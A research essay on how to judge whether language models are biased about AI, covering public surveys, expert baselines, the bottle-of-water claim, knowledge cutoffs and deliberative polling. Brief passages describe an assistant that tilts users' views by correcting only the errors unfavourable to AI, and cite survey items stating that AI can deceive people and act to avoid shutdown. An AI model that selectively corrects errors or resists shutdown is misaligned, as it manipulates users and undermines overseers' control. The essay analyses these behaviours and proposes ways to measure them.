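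A formula can also contain an unstated standard. The score in *Only a Little to the Left* runs from −1 for a left-leaning model to 1 for a right-leaning one, with 0 meaning no bias. The standard is therefore balance between left and right, which is different from matching the public. In a country where most people lean left, a model that represented the public would count as biased.

For many questions, the standard is easy to choose. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) reports that models overestimate salaries in AI-related jobs more than in similar jobs elsewhere. The standard there is what those jobs pay, which no opinion poll could change. Bias is hardest to establish when people disagree about the standard itself, as they do on many questions about AI policy.

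### Can researchers simply define the public as the standard?

A researcher might object that none of this is necessary if a study defines "bias" as distance from the public, because a model that is far from the public is then biased by definition. Danks and London use the word in much the same way, without accusing anyone of anything, when they say that aerospace engineering has a statistical bias. In the identity, this definition sets S equal to P, so the second bracket is zero and the whole gap is the model's bias.

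This convention is harmless if a study reports only that the model's answers are unrepresentative, as Santurkar and colleagues do by calling their score "representativeness". It becomes a problem when a researcher treats the gap as an error or as unfair treatment. The definition doesn't allow for the public being mistaken, so the model that correctly denies using a database has a bias of 40 points, while the model that shares the public's misconception has none.

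Bojić and colleagues go beyond the convention when they warn that optimistic models might make the public complacent. People are complacent only if they worry less than the danger warrants, so the warning depends on how dangerous AI is. The average answer of 337 participants cannot show that. Bojić and colleagues may be right about the danger, but they would need evidence about AI to establish it.

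Research on party politics has a similar problem. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that shows voters how closely their views match each party's. The models, especially the larger ones, agreed most with left-leaning parties, and the researchers call this a bias. But no one calls a voter biased for agreeing most with one party on the quiz. As with Frieda, whether the result shows bias depends on the role. If an assistant used by millions of people ought not to favour any party, the models fall short of that norm. It may well be a good norm, but the quiz results can't establish that it is.

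*Large Language Model Psychometrics* also moves between the two ideas, writing first of "misalignment" with human opinion and then of "bias".

Philosophers disagree about whether calling something biased always criticizes it. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against recognizing a sense of "bias" that carries no negative judgment. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that not all neutral uses of the word are mistakes. Kelly has a strong case in statistics, where no one criticizes a coin by calling it biased. But people rely on chatbots for answers, so a headline that calls one biased about AI will sound like a criticism however the study defines the word.

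Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing another word. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, note that political scientists avoid the term "political bias" because people typically use it to mean a deviation from neutrality, which has no clear definition. They instead study ideology, meaning a pattern in the positions a model expresses, and place 43 models on the same scales as US legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters. They can then report that a single model can be to the left of committed Democrats on some topics and to the right of committed Republicans on others, without deciding where it ought to be.

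## What if the public has the facts wrong?

An answer to a factual question should be judged by whether it is true, and polls sometimes show that most people get such questions wrong. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a prompt. They released the full dataset, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reports the results.

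| What the chatbot is doing | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned (correct) | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

The misconception about databases is therefore common, and a model that matched the public here would be wrong about how it works 72% of the time. Interviewing only regular chatbot users would not help, because 27% of them chose the correct description and 44% chose the database description.

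The correct option is a simplification. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists "just autocomplete" as a misconception because how developers train a base model doesn't determine what the finished system can do. Many chatbots can also search the web before replying, although they still compose the reply token by token. A careful answer in free text might fit none of the four options exactly. But a model has no good reason to choose the database option, let alone to choose it 45% of the time.

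Some apparent errors are about vocabulary. Many people seem to know that AI systems make things up without knowing that specialists call this hallucination. In the same poll, only 51% knew what the word meant, and 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Three months earlier, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, had used plain language to ask 1,503 US adults about AI's mistakes. In that survey, which Google ran with the Ad Council's research institute, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and most thought it at least sometimes makes up things that don't exist.

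### A bottle of water per prompt

The claim that one chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water began with a more modest estimate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, worked out how much water OpenAI's GPT-3 consumed in Microsoft's data centres. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and many data centres remove the heat by evaporating water. Power plants consume more water to generate the electricity. For one request, the estimate is

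$$\text{water} = e \times \big(w_{\text{on-site}} + \text{PUE} \times w_{\text{off-site}}\big)$$

Here e is the energy the servers use, the two w terms are the litres consumed per kilowatt-hour for cooling and for generating electricity, and PUE is the data centre's total energy use divided by that of its servers. With US averages and about 0.004 kilowatt-hours per request, this gives

$$0.004 \times (0.55 + 1.17 \times 3.14) \approx 0.0169 \text{ litres}$$

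A response of 150 to 300 words uses 16.9 millilitres (mL) of water, of which only 2.2 mL evaporates in the data centre, so a 500 mL bottle covers about 30 responses. The number depends heavily on location, from about 10 responses per bottle in Washington state to 70 in Ireland. The researchers summarized it as roughly 10 to 50.

Journalists and others soon left out the number of responses. In April, Syed (2023), in *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology*, introduced an interview with the researchers by promising to reveal how much water a single ChatGPT conversation might "drink". A conversation might use a bottle if it had 30 replies, but not if it had two. An undated flyer from the Indiana Geological and Water Survey, *The Real Water Cost of Artificial Intelligence*, gives 16.9 ounces, a full bottle, for "a single conversation" without stating its length. BGR's *ChatGPT Just Writing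 An Email Is Consuming Far More Water* went further and attributed the whole 500 mL to one GPT-3 query.

A second estimate then made the claim of a bottle of water per prompt look official. In September 2024 the Washington Post worked with Shaolei Ren, one of the 2023 researchers, to estimate the water use of OpenAI's newer GPT-4. Crouse (2024) reported the result, 519 mL for one 100-word email, in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*. In January 2025 Thier (2025) calculated in *California wildfires raise alarm on water-guzzling AI like ChatGPT* that one email a week for a year would use 27 litres. ECOticias was still repeating the per-email figure in June 2026, in *A 100-word email written with ChatGPT may use about 17.6 fluid ounces* (2026).

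Nearly all of the increase came from one assumption behind the newspaper's figure, that an email takes 140 watt-hours, 35 times the energy of a GPT-3 request. The independent writer Masley points this out in *I might have found the specific way*. Multiplying 0.14 kilowatt-hours by the US rates for cooling and electricity (0.55 + 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour) gives 517 mL, almost exactly the published number. But 140 watt-hours is hard to believe. A server of the kind that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so one email would have occupied the whole machine for 50 seconds, whereas such servers handle many prompts at once and take a few seconds over each.

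The origin of the 140 is less clear. Masley suspects that Ren scaled up measurements of a smaller model in proportion to GPT-4's rumoured size, and quotes a podcast in which Ren describes doing something similar. But Ren told the news site Sentient that the energy estimate came from EcoLogits, an organization that models the footprint of AI services. According to Sentient's *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, he defends the number as the best available in 2024 but says it "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT or today's optimized systems". In Bateman and Masley (2026), *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?*, Masley goes further and says that Ren "no longer agrees with the statistic at all". Whether the number was ever right is still in dispute, but Ren has withdrawn it as a description of current chatbots, which is enough to make it the wrong answer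 today.

### What a prompt uses now

| Estimate | Water | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 request, US average (Li and colleagues) | 16.9 mL | Cooling and electricity |
| GPT-4, 100-word email, 2024 (Washington Post and Ren) | 519 mL | Cooling and electricity |
| Average ChatGPT query, June 2025 (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive) | 0.3 mL | Not explained |
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 (Google) | 0.26 mL | Cooling only |
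| Mistral, 400-token response, 2025 (Mistral AI) | 45 mL | Life-cycle assessment with France's environmental agency |
| ChatGPT 5.5, one email (EcoLogits, in Sentient) | 6.1 mL | Modelled from hardware, software and power grid |

Three of the four recent figures come from companies that sell chatbots, and Google's is the best documented. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered Google's machines, including idle ones, and found that the median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours. To estimate water use, they subtracted the data centre's overhead energy and multiplied the rest by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, Google's average for cooling, which gave 0.26 mL. This leaves out the water that power plants consume. Adding it at the US average of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour raises the total to about 1 mL, or about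 500 prompts per half-litre bottle.

Google's comparison with earlier research exaggerates its improvement. Elsworth and colleagues call Google's figure of 0.26 mL "orders of magnitude" below an earlier estimate of 50 mL. Ren objected that this compares Google's on-site water use with his highest estimate of total water use, as Digital Watch reports in *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt*. Counting only on-site water, 0.26 mL is about an eighth of the 2.2 mL for GPT-3. That is still a large improvement, but much smaller than the 190-fold difference Google's comparison suggests.

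Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, so the average prompt may use much more. They left out training, and Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) notes that they also left out image and video generation. In *Uncovering the tangled story behind AI's water use*, from the science-writing organization CASW, Ren says that nobody knows the true footprint of a query and that the companies' figures are not directly comparable. The standard here is therefore a range of estimates. Even so, the highest recent estimate in the table is less than a tenth of a bottle, so a model that denies the bottle claim is right whichever estimate proves best.

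AI's water use may still be a problem. Total use can rise even as water per prompt falls, because people send more prompts. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, finds in companies' own reports that total use is rising. Water use can also matter more in a particular town than the national total suggests. Masley, quoted in Willison (2025), estimates that all US data centres accounted for about 0.2% of the country's freshwater consumption in 2023. But according to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), the West and Southwest have roughly 20% of US servers and around 70% of the industry's water-scarcity footprint, which gives more weight to water where it is scarce. Someone in Arizona may believe the bottle figure and still have other good reasons to oppose a new data centre.

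### When the survey contains the error

In May 2023, more than a year before the newspaper article, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 US adults whether they were aware that an average ChatGPT conversation needs about 16 ounces of water. In Verasight's *Most Americans don't realize ChatGPT conversations use water* (2023), 66% answered no, 10% answered yes and 25% chose "What's ChatGPT?".

Asking whether people are aware of something presents it as a fact. By the 2023 estimate, 28 responses use 16 ounces (473 mL) of water, and nothing in the question indicates that an average conversation is that long. A respondent who knew that data centres use water but doubted the amount had no good option. Answering "yes" meant accepting the figure, and answering "no" meant being counted among those who, according to Verasight's headline, didn't realize that ChatGPT uses water at all. We therefore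 can't tell from the poll how many people believed the claim. The poll may also have spread the claim, since the question presented the figure as true to all 1,000 respondents.

If a researcher gave this question to a model, the comparison would be worthless. A model that answered "yes" would appear better informed than 90% of the public for accepting a doubtful number. If it answered "no", it would agree with the majority, but the score would not show whether it had good reason to reject the claim or had never encountered it. The best reply is to challenge the question, which a multiple-choice format would record as a missing answer. Researchers have to check the facts in a factual question before they treat a gap between the model and the public as an error by either side.

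### Repeating what people get wrong

Developers had reason to avoid copying human mistakes well before researchers began comparing models with polls. *TruthfulQA* (2021), an early test of truthfulness in language models, targets "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. The bottle claim could easily become one, because hundreds of web pages repeat it and models learn to predict web text. *TruthfulQA* argues that building larger models is unlikely to solve this, since a larger model may just be better at predicting what people write, including their mistakes.

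The test counts a false answer as a failure however many people believe it, so it conflicts with the representativeness score on questions like Searchlight's. When a question has a known answer, developers have little reason to prefer the representativeness score unless they want to simulate survey responses.

*TruthfulQA* gives no reason to trust models over people in general, though. The large models of 2021 were much less truthful on it than humans. Those models have since been replaced, but when a model and the public disagree about a fact, the model may still be the one repeating a popular mistake.

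### Errors from old training data

Models can also be wrong because their training data stop at a certain date, a source of error that most people don't share. The gap between that date and a model's release varies widely. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (Metehan, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of December 2025, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash came out in May 2026 with a cutoff of January 2025. Without a web search or newer information from later training, Gemini 3.5 Flash would have had access to the 2024 bottle estimate but not to the measurement that Google published seven months after the cutoff.

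Telling a model today's date does not fully solve this. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested which year models treat as the present, both by asking them for the current year and by giving them the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", to see whether they continued with a past-tense verb or a present or future one. The first year for which the past tense becomes less likely is the model's implicit current year. In 13 base models, this year was on average only 10 months from the end of the training data.

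The researchers then told models that it was some other year, testing 351 years in all. When asked directly, the models gave the new year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by their verbs shifted to match only 1.7% of the time. So a model can state the date correctly and still write as if an earlier year were the present. The base models were years old and had at most 20 billion parameters, but newer systems have had trouble with dates too. Digital Watch reports in *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* that Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024, accused a researcher of trickery for telling it that the year was 2025. It accepted the date once it could go online.

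A delay of a year or two matters more for AI than for most subjects, because AI changes faster. Google reports that the energy used per Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. A model that relies on older text will tend to overstate how much energy a prompt uses and understate what AI can do. If such a model rates AI's abilities lower than the public does, the public may be right, because people have used systems released after the model's data ended. This is an inference from how the models handle dates, since van Adrichem and colleagues did not ask them about AI. A researcher could test it by turning off web search and asking models about AI achievements from before and after their cutoffs.

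Models also make the opposite mistake of overrating their own abilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, found that every model it tested was overconfident when predicting whether it would succeed at a given task. On tasks with many steps, several of the leading models became more overconfident as they went along. A model could therefore underrate AI in general because its information is old, and still overrate its own chances on a particular task.

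Better self-knowledge might one day reduce both errors. In Kauk's study, 241 models put the risk of an AI catastrophe at around 10%. Kauk considers whether recent models base such estimates partly on their own capabilities as well as on what people have written. His data fit this idea but don't establish it, because training on the same published estimates could also make newer models agree more closely with one another. Until this is resolved, the fact that a model is an AI is weak evidence that its views on AI are better informed than the public's.

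### Correcting only one kind of mistake

People make mistakes about AI in both directions, so an accurate model will sometimes make AI look better to a user and sometimes worse.

| Claim | What is wrong with it | Effect of the correction on AI's image |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt uses a bottle of water | Recent estimates are under a tenth of that | Better |
| A language model is just autocomplete | It confuses the training method with what the system can do | Better |
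| A chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database | It generates text, which may be false | Worse |
| A Gemini prompt uses only five drops of water | The figure leaves out power plants | Worse |
| Concerns about data centres and water are fake | Local shortages are real | Worse |

The belief that a chatbot retrieves verified facts from a database is probably the most harmful of these to the people who hold it. As Mishra argues, they are likely to trust the chatbot more than they should. ISACA's *AI's Environmental Impact Is Harder to Measure Than It Looks* attributes the last claim to Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, and says that his statements lack nuance.

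Sometimes whether an answer counts as wrong depends on which estimate one accepts. In *From Perception to Action*, Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people, mostly academics, students and software developers, how much more energy a ChatGPT query uses than a Google search. The most common answer, from 48%, was five times as much. The researchers counted this as an underestimate because they put the true ratio at nearly ten, based on 0.3 to 0.4 watt-hours for the query and 0.04 for the search. But if the query used 0.24 watt-hours, Google's figure for a Gemini prompt, the ratio would be six, and "five times" would be the closest of the options. A model that "corrected" those people would replace one rough estimate with another. The truth is even less settled on questions such as whether chatbots have feelings.

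Now suppose an assistant corrects only the mistakes that make AI look bad. Ten users each hold one clear misconception. Five of them think too well of AI, which we can score as +1, and five think too badly of it, scored as −1. The average error is 0, so as a group they have no bias in the statistical sense. The assistant corrects the five who think too badly of AI and says nothing to the others:

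$$\text{before: } \frac{5(+1) + 5(-1)}{10} = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{after: } \frac{5(+1) + 5(0)}{10} = +0.5$$

Everything the assistant said was true, and half of the users are now better informed. But the users now think too highly of AI on average, because of which errors the assistant corrected. The assistant is biased by the standard of equal treatment, but a fact-checker who checked each statement separately would not detect it.

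To detect this, a researcher has to look at the errors the model lets pass as well as those it corrects. Suppose users bring an assistant 80 errors that make AI look worse than it is and 20 that make it look better. If the assistant corrects 90% of each kind, it will make 72 corrections in AI's favour and 18 against, simply because users made more errors of the first kind. If it instead corrected 36 of the 80 and 18 of the 20, the counts would be closer, but it would be twice as likely to correct an error of the second kind as one of the first. The researcher should therefore give the model equally clear errors of both kinds and compare the rates at which it corrects them.

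The researcher also has to check what the corrections leave out. An assistant could answer a question about the bottle by saying that a Gemini prompt uses a quarter of a millilitre, a figure that excludes the water used by power plants. If it mentioned that exclusion only to users who were already enthusiastic about AI, or only to users who were already worried, its answers would favour one side even though its correction rates were equal.

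## Are experts or informed citizens a better standard?

Many survey questions about AI concern the next ten or twenty years, or matters that scientists have not settled, so no one can check the answers yet. The most plausible standards to use instead of the truth are expert opinion and informed public opinion, meaning what the public would think if it knew the relevant facts.

### Where AI experts and the public differ

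Between August and October 2024, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. The earlier example of a forecast comes from their Pew study, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
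| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| More worried that regulation will be too lax than too strict | 56% | about 60% |

The experts are more favourable on the broad questions, but they are almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers. The two groups nearly agree on regulation and inaccurate information. Some of the remaining difference comes from people with no view. A third of the public were unsure whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, and 36% of those who chose expected a benefit.

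The two samples differ in quality. For the public, Pew used its randomly recruited panel and weighted the answers. No one has a list of all AI experts, so McClain and colleagues could not sample them the same way. They collected the names of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, searched for their email addresses, and asked those who replied to confirm that they lived in the US and worked on AI. Because there are no population figures to weight the experts' answers by, the 56% describes only the experts who answered.

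The 56% figure for experts depends heavily on who was surveyed. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, so about three-quarters of the experts must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, the figure would have been about 50%. Women in the field were closer to men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect, than to their male colleagues.

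Experts' views also differ by employer. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The expert baseline therefore depends on whether a researcher recruits mainly from industry or from universities, at least on questions about companies.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found much less optimism among people who work on AI. In 2025 they surveyed 76 practitioners, from universities and industry, and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. Only 33% of the practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact on society, 23 points lower than in the Pew study, and 51% had a negative one. The public was again less favourable, at 10%.

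Several things could explain the difference. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, Reddit, social media and a survey-exchange site, and asked participants to pass the survey on, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to take part. They also asked about society over roughly ten years, whereas Pew asked about the United States over twenty. The choice of experts affects how we judge a model. The model in the earlier example, which answered "positive" 80% of the time, is too optimistic by 24 points if Pew's experts are the standard and by 47 points if these practitioners are.

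### When should a model defer to experts?

We trust a doctor's diagnosis because the doctor has seen many similar patients and learned what happened to them. AI experts know how the systems work, which most people don't, but none of them has watched AI change a country over twenty years and then compared the result with a forecast. So their advantage over the public is larger in judging what AI can do now than in predicting what it will do to society.

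How good a standard experts are also depends on whether they know about the subject of the question. The 21 conferences covered engineering, business, policy, social science and ethics, and everyone who replied counts equally on every question. An engineer who works on self-driving vehicles can probably predict better than most people when a truck will be able to drive itself. But whether haulage firms will then employ fewer drivers also depends on laws, insurance and the demand for freight, and a labour economist or a trucking company manager may know more about those.

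Experts also choose their field. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the people who could work on AI think it will do good and 60% do not, and that the optimists are twice as likely to take it up. Then 80 optimists will enter the field for every 60 others, so 57% of the entrants will be optimists before they have learned anything there. A gap like the one in the Pew study could therefore arise without any difference in knowledge. Self-selection can also work in the other direction. Some people go into AI research out of worry, and Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners who expect harm may stay in the field to steer it.

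Experts' financial interest in AI is a further reason for caution. The 76% of experts who expect AI to benefit them personally may well be right, since many of them earn their living from it, but their own good prospects may make it easier for them to believe that everyone will benefit. Loakman and Lin also asked whether companies should be allowed to train models on publicly available data without explicit consent, and 31% of practitioners were in favour, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners have a potential conflict of interest, because easier access to data could help their careers.

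A financial stake doesn't make an opinion false, and members of the public have stakes of their own. An illustrator whose work was used to train a model has as much reason to oppose that use as an engineer has to support it. The difference in confidence between university and company experts is also hard to interpret. Company employees may trust their industry because it pays them, or because they have seen its safety work firsthand.

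Experts have no advantage on some questions. According to The Psychologist, the decision-making researcher Shane Frederick argued that on financial matters it is useful to copy people with higher cognitive ability, but that in a choice between an apple and an orange "Einstein's preference for apples seems irrelevant". Many survey questions about AI combine a forecast with a preference. Experts may deserve deference on the forecast, but deferring to them on the preference needs a separate argument.

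### Can AI become conscious?

It can be unclear who the experts are, even on a factual question. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as having a point of view of one's own, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. Some respondents estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by a given date.

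| Median answer | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Such a system exists now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| It will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| It will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| It will never exist | 10% | 25% |

Other respondents gave the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and the median was 2050 in both groups. Dreksler and colleagues combined all the forecasts of when such a system would arrive and found no significant difference between the researchers and the public, though the researchers were less likely to think it would never arrive.

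This agreement is not confirmation, or a standard to judge models against, because knowing how to train a neural network does not tell anyone which physical systems have feelings. Dreksler and colleagues note that philosophers of mind and neuroscientists have theoretical frameworks that AI researchers may lack, and recommend surveying them too. Surveying them might not settle the matter, since specialists in consciousness disagree about how to define and detect it. The AI researchers also disagreed widely with one another. Their estimates for 2100 had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100, and on average they were only "somewhat confident" in their forecasts.

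Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part. The invitation mentioned AI but not consciousness, which at least makes it less likely that they joined because of strong views on consciousness.

A model that puts the chance at 70% by 2100 would match the median AI researcher, but this would not give its answer much authority. If a model gave a different number, or described the disagreement without giving one, it would be hard to show that it was biased by any expert standard now available.

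The same survey shows that people can agree on a forecast and still want different policies. About 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17% of the researchers. Immediate government regulation was supported by 66% of the public and 41% of the researchers. The two groups expected such systems at about the same time, so different timelines can't explain much of the gap. They may have disagreed about the dangers, or about how much risk is acceptable.

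### Estimating what an informed public would think

Instead of asking experts, we can estimate what ordinary people would think if they knew more, and political scientists have developed a way to do this with survey data. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), Scott Althaus used factual questions in election surveys to measure how much each respondent knew about politics. He then estimated what each person would have said if they had been as well informed as the most knowledgeable respondents but had kept their own circumstances and interests, and added up the results.

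The economist Caplan, in *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure*, applied a similar method to a 1996 survey of 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists with doctorates. Critics had said that economists are cheerful about the economy because they are rich, secure and ideologically committed to free markets. Caplan wanted to know how much of the disagreement would remain without those differences. *What Makes People Think like Economists?* (Caplan 2001) reports that the economists did have much higher incomes and more secure jobs than the public, and that 95% of them were men. However, they placed themselves slightly to the left of the public on ideology.

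A simplified version for AI, with invented numbers, works like this. A researcher asks people how much they worry about AI taking jobs, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (a great deal), and records four other things about each person:

- K, their score on a test of knowledge about AI, from 0 to 1;
- I, their income bracket, from 1 to 9;
- J, how secure their job is, from 0 to 3;
- C, their ideology, from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative).

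A regression then finds the formula that best predicts worry from all four at once. Each coefficient is the difference in worry that goes with one more unit of that characteristic among people who are alike in the other three. Suppose the result is

$$\text{worry} = 1.9 - 0.6K - 0.05I - 0.15J + 0.1C$$

The researcher can now enter the average values for the public, for experts, and for hypothetical members of the public who know as much as the experts.

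| | K | I | J | C | Predicted worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Experts | 1 | 8 | 3 | −1 | 0.35 |
| Public with experts' knowledge | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |

The experts' worry score is 0.82 lower than the public's. Knowledge accounts for 0.42 of this gap, because giving the public the experts' knowledge lowers its score from 1.17 to 0.75. The other 0.40 comes from the experts' higher incomes, safer jobs and different politics. A model that scored 0.35, as the experts do, would have no bias by the standard of expert opinion, but its score would be 0.40 too low by the standard of informed opinion, because it would in effect reflect the outlook of people with secure, well-paid jobs.

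Caplan's survey asked a similar question, whether "technology is displacing workers" was a major reason (2), a minor reason (1) or no reason (0) why the economy was not doing better. The public averaged 1.26 and the economists 0.27, a gap of 0.99. Using a regression suited to ranked answers, Caplan then predicted that a typical member of the public would score 1.19 without an economist's training and 0.61 with it. That gap of 0.58 is about two-fifths smaller than the original. Economists still differed significantly from otherwise similar people on 31 of the survey's 37 questions, and Caplan concludes that the public is systematically mistaken about economics.

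The method has weaknesses that would carry over to AI. Caplan had no test of economic knowledge, so he compared economists with everyone else. His estimate therefore includes the effects of whatever else economists share, such as their colleagues' opinions and the temperament that led them to study economics. He also adjusted for general education along with income and job security. Because education is itself a kind of knowledge, some of the gap this removed may have come from knowledge rather than self-interest.

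The regression also cannot show that teaching people would change their minds. In *Intelligence makes people think like economists*, Caplan and Miller (2010) found that the apparent effect of education on economic beliefs dropped sharply once they controlled for intelligence. They consider this further reason to think the economists are right. But it also means that part of the apparent effect of schooling was really a difference in intelligence between people with more schooling and people with less. The same mistake is possible in a study of knowledge about AI.

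### Asking people after they have learned more

Deliberative polling avoids the problem by informing real people and asking them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed it in the 1980s. Organizers poll a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the original poll a second time.

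In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held such a forum on how AI chatbots should behave, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. The full report (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024) also includes data on a control group that did not deliberate. News can shift opinions about AI within weeks, and a control group lets organizers subtract that shift. If support for a proposal rose from 50% to 60% among participants and from 50% to 54% in the control group, deliberation would account for about 6 of the 10 points.

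In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) reanalysed the American part of this forum together with three deliberative polls on climate, taxes and democratic reform. Participants had rated proposals from 0 to 10 before and after deliberating. Deliberation reduced the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures their spread, by 0.13 points, and narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points. Learning and discussion brought people slightly closer together but did not produce a consensus. Informed opinion about AI is therefore still a range of views, and a model that always gave the same answer would not represent it.

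Hewitt and colleagues then tested whether a conversation with a chatbot has the same effect. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, either about proposals from those polls or, as a control, about travel. The models tended to shift people's views on the same proposals as deliberation had, and in the same direction. The travel conversations had no such effect. But talking to a model did not narrow the gap between the parties (it changed by +0.03 points), and the spread of views grew slightly. This is some evidence that the models' influence resembles that of balanced information. It is weak evidence about whether the models' own answers match informed opinion, because a model can lay out the arguments fairly and still pick an unusual answer on a survey.

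Later forums considered more specific questions. In October 2025, 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado deliberated on the rules in Colorado's AI law, which covers automated decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The following month, 503 people in the US and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but were open to those uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. A question offering only "positive" and "negative" as answers would not record that condition.

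Deliberative polls are expensive, and their results depend on the briefing materials. Meta helped run a forum on chatbots while developing chatbots of its own, and the partners in the forum on agents included Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, which have a commercial interest in the subject. Outside organizations such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, which is important because a briefing can mislead by omission, just as an assistant's corrections can.

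Having language models play the citizens would be much cheaper, but the results may not match those of real deliberation. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this on a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built simulated citizens from the survey records of real respondents, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate in 83 groups of six. The simulation did not reproduce the real participants' initial opinions or how those opinions changed. Using such a simulation to judge a model's views on AI would also be circular, because it would compare those views with a model's guess at what informed people think.

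### Does knowing more make people favour AI?

People who defend a model's optimism about AI sometimes assume that a better-informed public would share it. Two American surveys give opposite impressions of whether this is true, and each result suits the organization that published it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults that included a 16-item quiz on what AI can already do. The survey counted respondents as "not bought in" if they thought a kind of AI should never be developed, or should be developed only once its developers had confirmed it was safe and controllable.

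| Quiz score | Not bought in to expert-level AI | Not bought in to superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| High (12 to 16 correct) | 71% | 72% |
| Moderate (8 to 11) | 58% | 64% |
| Low (0 to 7) | 45% | 49% |

The 71% is probably a misprint for 61%, because the published shares of high scorers who were not bought in, ambiguous and bought in add up to 109%. A figure of 61% would also fit the overall figure of 57%. The results for superhuman AI don't have this problem, and they also show that high scorers tend to be more cautious.

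But the quiz may have helped produce this tendency. Two of its questions were whether AI can already deceive people and whether it can already act to avoid being shut down, and the correct answer to both was yes. Someone who follows news about the dangers of AI would know this, so a high score partly measures exposure to warnings. The high scorers were also older, and older people were more cautious overall. A regression like Caplan's could separate the effects of age and knowledge, but Bryson Gillette compares only the raw percentages.

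Other measures in the same survey show the opposite pattern. Support for unrestricted development was 46% among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert and 52% among those who worked in AI, compared with 39% among people with low quiz scores. Informed people are therefore more cautious if "informed" means scoring well on the quiz, but less cautious if it means working in the field or feeling knowledgeable. Knowledge also seems to go with stronger views about both the benefits and the risks. High scorers were more likely than low scorers to consider curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI (91% versus 68%) and the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI (79% versus 48%).

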